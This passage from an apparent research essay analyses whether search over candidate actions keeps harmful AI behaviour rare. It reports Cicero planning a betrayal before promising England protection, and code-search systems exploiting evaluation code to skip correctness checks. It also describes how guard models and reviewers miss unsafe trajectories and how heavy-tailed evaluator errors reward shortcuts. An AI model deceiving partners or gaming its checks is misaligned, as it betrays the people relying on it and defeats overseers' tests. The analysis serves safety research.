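with λ = 0.003. In the example above, it would choose the rare move whenever that move's expected value was higher by more than about 0.014, and would then choose it every time. Carey's objection to maximizing a weighted sum of score and similarity to people applies here, since no fixed limit holds for the probability ratio.

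### Honest messages and broken promises

Cicero's messages came from a language model trained on about 40,000 human games with dialogue. For each message, the planner supplied an *intent*, a set of moves for Cicero and the player it was addressing. Cicero's part of the intent for the current turn was the move it planned to make. The model learned how messages relate to intents from human messages that a second network had labelled with likely moves. That network had learned from situations in which the players did not seem to be lying.

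A further filter was meant to remove candidate messages that did not fit the intent, and it caught about 65% of them in a test. Another removed messages that would lower Cicero's expected value, for instance by telling an opponent where it was about to attack. Even if every message Cicero sent matched its plan, it could therefore still mislead someone by leaving things out.

The larger gap was between what Cicero said and what it did later in the turn. Cicero recalculated its intents whenever it sent or received a message, and at the end of the turn it played the latest one. Suppose it truthfully tells England that it plans to leave the Channel. Germany then offers a better deal, the planner finds a more valuable move, and Cicero attacks England. Cicero sent a true message and later chose the best move it had found, but together they amount to a betrayal. The anchor policy depended on the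 conversation, so the promise had some influence on the move, but the small λ made that influence weak.

Bakhtin and colleagues say they controlled the dialogue so that Cicero was "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They acknowledge that it sometimes contradicted its plans and did not consider how its messages would affect relationships over a whole game. Park and colleagues, in *AI Deception* (2023), reject the description of Cicero as largely honest. They found cases in the game transcripts where it broke agreements. As Austria, for example, it attacked Russia after the two made a non-aggression agreement. As France, it agreed to a demilitarized zone with England and soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England.

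Replanning could explain both of these cases, but not another that Park and colleagues describe. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards reported to Germany that they were ready to attack. Cicero had planned the betrayal before it made the promise. One possible explanation is that an intent lists moves and cannot express a conditional promise such as "I will help if someone attacks", so the filter may have had nothing to compare the promise with.

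The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Bakhtin and colleagues describe how closely Cicero's messages matched its plans at the time. Experts who checked 126 situations found a match in about nine out of ten messages. Park and colleagues ask whether Cicero kept its commitments, but they give examples rather than a rate, so their account doesn't show how often it broke them. Diplomacy also allows betrayal, and human players commonly betray each other, so the anchor policy already included it. Cicero is therefore weak evidence that search makes an honest proposer dishonest, but strong evidence that checking each message does not make a system keep its promises.

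### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

Researchers argued about the general form of premise 4 before agents like these existed. Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, proposed *capability amplification*, in which many copies of a fairly weak, aligned agent work together on questions that one copy could not answer. Developers would then train a new agent to imitate the group and repeat the process with copies of that agent. Christiano offered AlphaGo, a Go program that learned from its own search, as a model for this.

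Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, objected in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* that he could see no concrete setup in which all the parts of the scheme would work at once. One of his arguments resembles the spa booking on a larger scale. In it, a group of agents jointly carries out an advanced method of training neural networks that none of them understands. No member can tell whether the group is using the method for good or evil, so their good intentions do not ensure a good outcome. He concluded that a system of aligned parts is not always aligned, and asked for a narrower assumption that would be true.

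Christiano replied that he had never relied on the broad one. In his view, a system becomes misaligned because of some specific optimization pressure. He aimed to start with weak agents that do no problematic optimization internally and to combine them without adding any. A critic answered that saying one has removed the pressure is a strong claim, and Christiano said that removing it was a goal, not something he had achieved.

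Neither side's position supports premise 4 as it stands. An evaluator that selects among proposals adds optimization pressure, so Christiano's defense would apply to a search only if that pressure does not favor bad outcomes. SEAM suggests that meeting this condition may not be enough. Nothing in its tasks rewarded harm to Mei Lin, yet most of the models tested without thinking booked the hot tub. This result does not refute Christiano, who was concerned with systems that pursue bad goals rather than with careless systems. But the confinement argument is meant to show that outcomes will be acceptable, so it has to cover both kinds of system.

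### Reviewing the whole plan

A defender of the confinement argument can reply that the proposer, or another model, should review the whole plan before the agent acts, and so see the credentials and the email together. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that this can work well if the reviewer starts afresh. They showed models the pages of a task and asked whether to proceed or stop. With thinking, the models said to stop in 90–97% of the harmful tasks and 9–15% of the harmless ones. When the same models acted as agents, they carried out 18–51% of the harms, even though they had answered "stop" to 81–89% of those when asked. Making that answer binding would have prevented most of this harm, but would also have blocked about one harmless task in eight.

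The same kind of question prevented much less harm when asked partway through the task. Zhou and colleagues restarted DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at the last page before confirmation and asked it whether the action should go ahead. This lowered the rate of harmful bookings by only 5.3 percentage points without thinking and 11.5 with it. When the decisive fact was in an email the agent had read several screens earlier, the model said to stop in only 2–14% of harmful tasks. A review therefore needs to include the relevant pages, and a model that has reached the last step may no longer use them.

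Specialized reviewers have a different weakness. They can miss unsafe tool use even when their internal activations distinguish it from safe use. *Agent Safety from Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) describes an agent that, while reconciling an invoice, pays the right supplier the right amount even though the user had authorized only a review. Jiao and Anderson tested guard models on pairs of trajectories with identical messages and actions, where only the tool's description made one trajectory unsafe. The guards' verdicts were no better than chance, but a simple calculation on their internal activations gave the unsafe trajectory the higher score up to 94% of the time.

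Jiao and Anderson used this signal to build a better reviewer. On six benchmarks, its macro-F1 score averaged 86.2 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard. Macro-F1 averages performance on safe and unsafe trajectories, and both misses and false alarms lower it. But when Jiao and Anderson left each benchmark out of the training data in turn, the new reviewer scored 65.7 and the existing guard 61.1, so most of the improvement depended on training on similar cases.

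Another approach gives the proposer itself information about the history. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who asks for one function that returns a delete command, another that returns the name of the top-level directory, and finally a program that runs the two together. Before each action, the paper's method compresses the whole trajectory into a short internal signal and feeds it to the model. With this method, attacks succeeded less than 8% of the time, compared with about 20–34% for the strongest rival defense. This strengthens premise 1 of the confinement argument, because it makes harmful proposals rarer after a suspicious history. The training examples were attacks that a user had deliberately divided into steps, so the method may work less well against harm that nobody intended.

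A reviewer also cannot use information that the agent never collected. In some SEAM tasks, the fact about the person was in an email that the agent had no need to open. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with thinking opened it in 6% of runs, and 92.7% of all runs ended in the harmful booking. It stopped in eight of the nine runs where it opened the email. A reviewer reading the record of one of the other runs would find nothing wrong. Reviewing a plan written in advance has the same limitation, since the office agent does not know what a file contains until it opens it. If the review waits until the agent has collected all the facts, the agent may already have sent its email.

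A reviewer's mistakes matter more in a search because the system can submit many plans. If its mistakes were independent, a reviewer that misses one harmful plan in ten would let through at least one of 16 harmful plans 81% of the time. Whether the search then picks that plan depends on what else the evaluator rewards.

The record of a single run may also be too short to show a pattern of harm. If the office starts a new run for each expense claim, the agent could reject every doubtful claim without asking the claimant, and each run would contain only one rejection. A reviewer would have to compare runs to see the pattern.

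## What the evaluator selects for

Premise 3 of the confinement argument is that the search rarely picks what the proposer rarely proposes. The rate of unacceptable choices cannot exceed N × ε with any evaluator, but how close it comes to that limit depends greatly on which evaluator is used.

### One rare step under different evaluators

Suppose one proposal in 10,000 is unacceptable and the system chooses among 100 candidates. If the evaluator's scores are unrelated to whether a candidate is acceptable, the system picks an unacceptable one 0.01% of the time, as it would without selection. If the evaluator always ranks unacceptable candidates first, the rate rises to 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 1%. If it always ranks them last, the system picks one only when all 100 candidates are unacceptable, which has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

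The earlier formula for the probability ratio, N × uᴺ⁻¹, covers the cases in between:

| Where the evaluator ranks the unacceptable step | Rate with 100 candidates | Rate with 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Always first | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 99th percentile | 0.4% | 0.0004% |
| 95th percentile | 0.006% | practically zero |
| No relation to the harm | 0.01% | 0.01% |

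A larger search is therefore not always riskier. A search over 1,000 candidates will almost never choose a step at the 99th percentile of the evaluator's ranking, because another candidate almost always ranks higher. As the number of candidates grows, the choice depends more on which steps the evaluator ranks at the very top.

### Why a shortcut can rank first

Most evaluators in search systems score progress on the task. In the expense example, altering the claim scored highest because it made the totals agree. Forging an approval or using a colleague's password would also score well because it would advance the task. Safety training makes a model rarely propose such steps even though they work, so an evaluator that checks only whether a step works will often rank them near the top.

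Other unacceptable steps, such as insulting the claimant or deleting the bank statement, don't help with the task. The same evaluator would rank them low, so the search would make them rarer. Selecting for task success therefore tends to remove harmful steps only when they don't help with the task, and to promote the ones that do.

How often the system takes a shortcut also depends on how many honest proposals score equally well. Suppose that altering the claim and finding the missing receipt both earn the top score, and the system breaks ties at random. If one proposal in ten finds the receipt, a set of 100 candidates contains about ten honest solutions, and the system alters the claim in about 0.1% of decisions. If no receipt exists, the rate is 1%. The tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggested that proposers also misbehave most when no honest solution exists.

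### Thin and heavy tails

A candidate can also rank first because the evaluator is wrong about it. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the score as

U = V + X

where V is the candidate's true value and X is the evaluator's error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, according to which a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Selection favors a large V and a large X alike. Which of the two it finds depends on the tails of their distributions, meaning how quickly the probability of extreme values falls.

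Suppose first that V and X are independent and both follow a standard bell curve. Candidates that score 10 then have an average true value of 5, and those that score 20 have an average of 10. Each extra point of score adds half a point of true value on average, so stricter selection keeps yielding better candidates.

Now suppose the error exceeds x with probability 1/x³. An error above 10 occurs once in 1,000 candidates, while a true value above 10 occurs about once in 10²³, so almost every score above 10 comes from an error. Candidates that score above 10 have an average true value of about 0.3. For those that score above 100, the average is about 0.03, barely better than a random draw.

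A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is heavy-tailed and the true value has a lighter tail, then, under some further conditions, the average true value of candidates above a threshold returns to the base average as the threshold rises. If the error has a thin enough tail and the true value has no upper limit, the average rises without limit. Both results assume the error and true value are independent. A quantilizer also keeps candidates above a threshold, so with heavy-tailed errors and a very small q, it would gain almost nothing over its base distribution.

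*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) extends this to best-of-N when true value has an upper limit, as when an answer can be no better than correct. Suppose that a proposer answers correctly 10% of the time and correct answers score one point higher on average. With bell-curve errors in the scores, accuracy approaches 100% as the number of candidates, N, grows. With heavy-tailed errors, it may rise at first but eventually returns to 10%. With Laplace errors, whose tails shrink by a constant factor for each extra point, accuracy levels off at 23% if the errors have a scale of 1, or at 45% if the scale is 0.5.

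If the search's results fall back to the proposer's average, the safety failure is mild. The search wastes its computation, but it selects unacceptable candidates about as often as the proposer writes them. Outcomes are worse than this only if the evaluator's errors favor bad candidates.

### When bad candidates have more varied scores

Such errors don't have to favor bad candidates on average. They only have to vary more. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both kinds of score follow bell curves, the average scores matter most when N is small and the spreads matter most when N is large. If wrong answers have a lower average but a wider spread, accuracy first rises and then falls toward zero. The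 turn comes at roughly

N* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)]

where the spreads are standard deviations. Suppose that correct answers score one point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.25, the turn comes at about 3,000 candidates. If theirs is 1.5, it comes at about seven. The formula is a rough guide to scale and does not give the best N exactly.

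Unacceptable steps could easily have this wider spread, because many shortcuts fail badly and a few succeed completely. Suppose acceptable steps have an average score of 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and unacceptable ones have an average of 4 with a standard deviation of 2. With ε at 1 in 10,000, the approximate rates are:

| Candidates | Chance of choosing an unacceptable step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
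| 16 | 0.006% |
| 100 | 0.014% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% |

A developer who tested this system with 16 candidates would correctly conclude that searching made it safer, but would be wrong to expect the same with 1,000.

Developers often grade a reward model by how many pairs of answers it ranks correctly, which doesn't reveal this problem. Yano and colleagues show that this pairwise accuracy determines whether a second candidate helps, while the tails determine what happens as more are added. Gui and colleagues ran simulations in which the evaluator made larger errors on worse outputs, and found that best-of-N could do worse than a random draw. One evaluator that failed had a ranking accuracy of 82.8%.

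### What tests of reward models have found

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random token sequences and 16,000 texts written by a chat model. Most sets of scores looked like a bell curve, and one was ambiguous. Thin-tailed scores suggest that the reward model's errors are also thin-tailed, but don't prove it.

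They also searched directly for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the chat model's probability of writing it was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. This supports the confinement argument, because no realistic best-of-N search would draw that sequence, while an optimizer free to write any text could find it.

As shown earlier, best-of-N limits rare outputs more tightly than a KL penalty does, and this difference matters when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose again that errors exceed x with probability 1/x³, so that one output in a billion has an error above 1,000. Training could raise the share of such outputs to one in 1,000, which would increase the average score by more than a point with a KL divergence of only about 0.013 nats. Best-of-100 can raise that share to at most one in ten million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic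 Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a broad class of score distributions, which includes some heavy-tailed ones but not power laws like 1/x³. For this class, the average score under best-of-N can grow no faster than a power of log N, so best-of-N avoids the most severe form of the problem.

Even so, best-of-N often gets worse as N grows. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the preference labels were wrong, about the rate at which human annotators disagree. Performance declined beyond 16 candidates. Kwa and colleagues suspect that when thin-tailed reward models fail, it is because their errors depend on quality. They construct an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality but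 occur only for mediocre outputs, which then receive all the highest scores.

Gui and colleagues found fewer failures across several kinds of task, proposers and reward models. Adding candidates rarely reduced performance, and did so only in code generation. But they had only 32 answers per prompt, so these results don't establish what would happen with hundreds or thousands. In a separate experiment with 256 answers per problem, the clearest failure occurred when one reward model was given answers to contest problems without the questions. Accuracy peaked at four candidates instead of 64, and by 256 it had fallen six percentage points from that peak. It barely declined when a placeholder replaced the question, so the unfamiliar format was probably as much a cause as the missing information.

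Small tests reveal little about an evaluator's top outputs. If two evaluators differ only in how good their top 0.01% of outputs are, their success rates can differ by at most 0.16 percentage points in a test with 16 candidates, 1 point with 100, and 63 points with 10,000.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding the best number of candidates in advance. Under the paper's assumptions, the true reward has at most one peak as the number of candidates grows, and the procedure locates it. HedgeTune needs a sample of outputs with both their scores and their true rewards. If a harm occurs once in 10,000 proposals, a developer would have to label tens of thousands of proposals correctly to locate the peak.

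### When best-of-N is optimal

The cap on the probability ratio also limits how badly an evaluator can mislead the system on average. Let e be the evaluator's typical error on the proposer's ordinary outputs (the root mean square, to be exact). The average error on the selected outputs equals the average, over ordinary outputs, of the probability ratio times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most e times the square root of the average squared ratio. The ratio averages one and never exceeds N, so its square averages at most N. Therefore

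average error on selected outputs ≤ √N × e

With a typical error of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.2 for 16 candidates and 0.5 for 100. At 400 candidates it reaches 1, the full range of the scale, so it no longer guarantees anything.

Real errors can come fairly close to this limit if they are concentrated in a few outputs. Suppose an evaluator is perfect on 99.75% of outputs but gives the top score to the remaining 0.25%, which are worthless. The evaluator's typical error is 0.05. The chance that at least one of these worthless outputs is among the candidates is 22% with 100 candidates and 63% with 400. Developers who checked the evaluator on a few hundred ordinary outputs might miss the flaw.

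Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) use this kind of reasoning in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* to compare best-of-N with every method that can only sample from a proposer and score the results. They measure how far the chosen answer falls short of a good reference policy. For best-of-N, one part of this shortfall shrinks as N grows, because good answers become more likely to appear, while the other part grows like √N × e, so the best N is an intermediate value.

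With that N, best-of-N is about as good as any method can be, provided the reference policy doesn't make any answer many times likelier than the proposer does. Without this condition, the shortfall of best-of-N can be proportional to e^(2/3), while that of a better method would be proportional to e. For e = 0.001, these shortfalls are about 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The worst-case shortfall keeps growing as N increases past its best value.

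### A pessimistic alternative

Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It aims for the distribution

new probability = old probability × max(0, (score − λ) / β)

The developer chooses β, and the program sets λ so that the probabilities add up to one. It then draws candidates one after another and accepts each with a probability proportional to the factor on the right.

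In the expense example, where the four actions had scores of 9, 8, 6 and 5, setting β to 0.5 gives λ = 5.275. The program then alters the claim 7.5% of the time, searches for a second receipt 49% of the time, flags the claim 43.5% of the time and never emails the claimant. Best-of-10 altered the claim 9.6% of the time and best-of-100 would alter it 63% of the time, but the pessimistic method stays at 7.5% however many samples it draws. Like a quantilizer, it has a fixed cap on the probability ratio, which here is about 20 for scores between 0 and 10.

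Huang and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and chemistry questions. With 8,192 candidates per question and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N made a small Microsoft model 5.6% less accurate on grade-school mathematics than it was with a single answer, while the pessimistic method made it 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers used the best value of β for each case. The pessimistic method mainly protects against an evaluator that turns out to be poor.

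Ichihara and colleagues study another kind of pessimism, which lowers the scores of unlikely candidates. They show that a version with a KL penalty is equivalent to preparing for an adversary who can lower any score, within a budget that allows larger reductions for rarer outputs. With a penalty strength of β, the adversary can take at most 0.7β points from an output with a base probability of 50%, but up to 9.2β points from one with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A rare candidate must therefore score much higher to be chosen, whether it is a shortcut or a good idea.

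### Sampling from a fixed target

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, avoid picking the top scorer at all. Their method, QAlign, aims for the distribution that, as described earlier, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β has in theory. It starts with one answer from the proposer, picks a random position in it and has the proposer rewrite everything after that point. The program accepts the new answer with probability

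min(1, exp[(new reward − old reward) / β] × old length / new length)

and otherwise keeps the old one. With β = 0.5 and equal lengths, it accepts every improvement, and it accepts an answer that scores one point lower 13.5% of the time. After many rounds, it returns the most common final answer among those it has collected, or for open-ended text the one most similar to the others.

Faria and Smith compared methods on five benchmarks, using a model with eight billion parameters and 1,024 samples per question. All the methods in the table used the same proposer, and all but the simple vote used the same reward model.

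| Method | Average score | MATH500 (contest mathematics) |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| Vote weighted by reward | 59.2% | 53.0% |
| Simple majority vote | 62.3% | 49.4% |
| QAlign | 67.1% | 58.0% |

With many samples, a simple vote that ignored the reward model did much better than best-of-N, which picks the answer the reward model scores highest. The reward model still contained useful information, since QAlign used it to beat the vote. Best-of-N's error rate fell at first as the number of samples grew, then began to rise. The rise came much later with a reward model trained specifically for grade-school mathematics.

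Voting offers some protection against a rare harmful answer, because one overrated candidate is not enough to win. But this protection weakens as the evaluator's error grows. If a rare answer scores five points above the rest and β is 0.5, the program accepts an ordinary replacement only about once in 22,000 attempts, so it keeps collecting the same answer, which then wins the vote. The N × ε limit also no longer applies, because each new proposal continues from text that the program has already selected.

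### Programs that exploited their scorers

These experiments measured wrong answers rather than harmful conduct. Searches that write and test programs provide examples closer to misconduct, because a program can score well by interfering with its own test.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster code for graphics processors. Outside users soon found that some of the reported speedups were false. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let its programs avoid the correctness check.

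Mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program search, had similar trouble. Terence Tao, one of them, reported in 2025 that the system was very good at finding weaknesses in the code that checked its solutions. For example, it returned degenerate solutions or exploited scoring that allowed too much approximation. The researchers had to write stricter checks.

Both systems build new candidates from earlier high-scoring ones, so an exploit that appears once can spread through later rounds. Best-of-N with a fixed prompt lacks this feedback. The models' safety training may not have made such programs rare, since an exploit can look like ordinary code. The cases are good evidence that searches find weaknesses their designers overlooked, but they don't show how often a search overcomes a trained reluctance.

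### Harm in text adventure games

Text adventure games come closer to a direct test of premise 3, because researchers can separate the proposer from the evaluator and count harmful acts. In 2020, Shunyu Yao and colleagues built an agent called CALM for these games. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, on records of people playing so that it would propose plausible actions in each situation. A second network learned from the game score which of these actions to take.

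In 2021, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 such games with labels for morally significant actions, including theft and violence. They added a moral filter to CALM that lowered an action's estimated value when a separate language model classified the action as immoral. With the filter, the agent did less harm and progressed about as far in the games. The proposer was the same with and without the filter, so the difference came from the evaluator.

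GPT-2 is a poor substitute for a safety-trained proposer. It had learned to imitate players, who steal and attack because the games reward it, so harmful proposals were probably common. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the evaluator largely determines which available actions an agent takes, but it cannot show how often a search would find harmful steps that safety training had made rare.

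### Evaluators that include safety

A developer can include safety in the score, as the moral filter did, or remove unsafe candidates before scoring the rest. If the score includes a penalty for harm, a high enough task score can outweigh it. Removing unsafe candidates first avoids this, provided the system recognizes the harm.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that removes candidates at every token. A candidate token's value is the probability that the complete answer will be safe if the proposer continues normally after that token. The filter discards every token whose value is below a threshold c and samples from the rest in proportion to their original probabilities. If the values are correct and at least one token always passes, the filtered system is at least as safe as the original for every prompt,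 and its chance of a safe answer never falls below c.

The filter sometimes interferes with answers that would have been safe anyway. For a prompt that the proposer answers safely with probability p, the share of safe answers affected is at most

c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

If the proposer is safe 99% of the time, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most 1% of its safe answers, and a threshold of 0.9 affects at most 9%. At 0.99 the limit reaches 100%, so the formula no longer guarantees that any safe answer will be unaffected. A strict threshold meant to make a rare harm rarer can therefore affect many safe answers.

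In practice, a classifier has to estimate the values. A small estimation error changes the filter's decision only if the true value is close to the threshold, whereas methods that reweight all tokens exponentially by their estimated safety can amplify small errors everywhere. Einbinder and colleagues describe how to set the threshold using a collection of known safe answers, so that the limit on unnecessary interference holds even when the values are estimated. This procedure controls false alarms but not the share of harmful answers that the filter misses.

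Selection makes those misses matter more. In the earlier example with 100 candidates, suppose the evaluator always ranks an unacceptable step first, but a filter removes 99% of such steps beforehand. The rate of unacceptable choices drops from 1% to 0.01%, the same as without search. If the filter removes only 90%, the rate is 0.1%, ten times the rate without search. If the filter always misses one kind of shortcut, it gives no protection against that kind.

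Another difficulty is that the value is defined as if the proposer will continue without selection. In the office task, one proposal in four is to reject a doubtful claim, and only an unbroken run of 20 rejections counts as unacceptable. After ten rejections, the proposer alone would complete the run about once in a million times, so the filter would register almost no danger. But a search with 16 candidates per step and an evaluator that favors rejection would complete it 90% of the time. Applied to whole steps with a threshold of 0.9, the filter would first intervene at the nineteenth rejection. To detect the danger earlier, a developer would have to estimate the values from runs of the complete search, and re-estimate them whenever the evaluator or the number of candidates changed.
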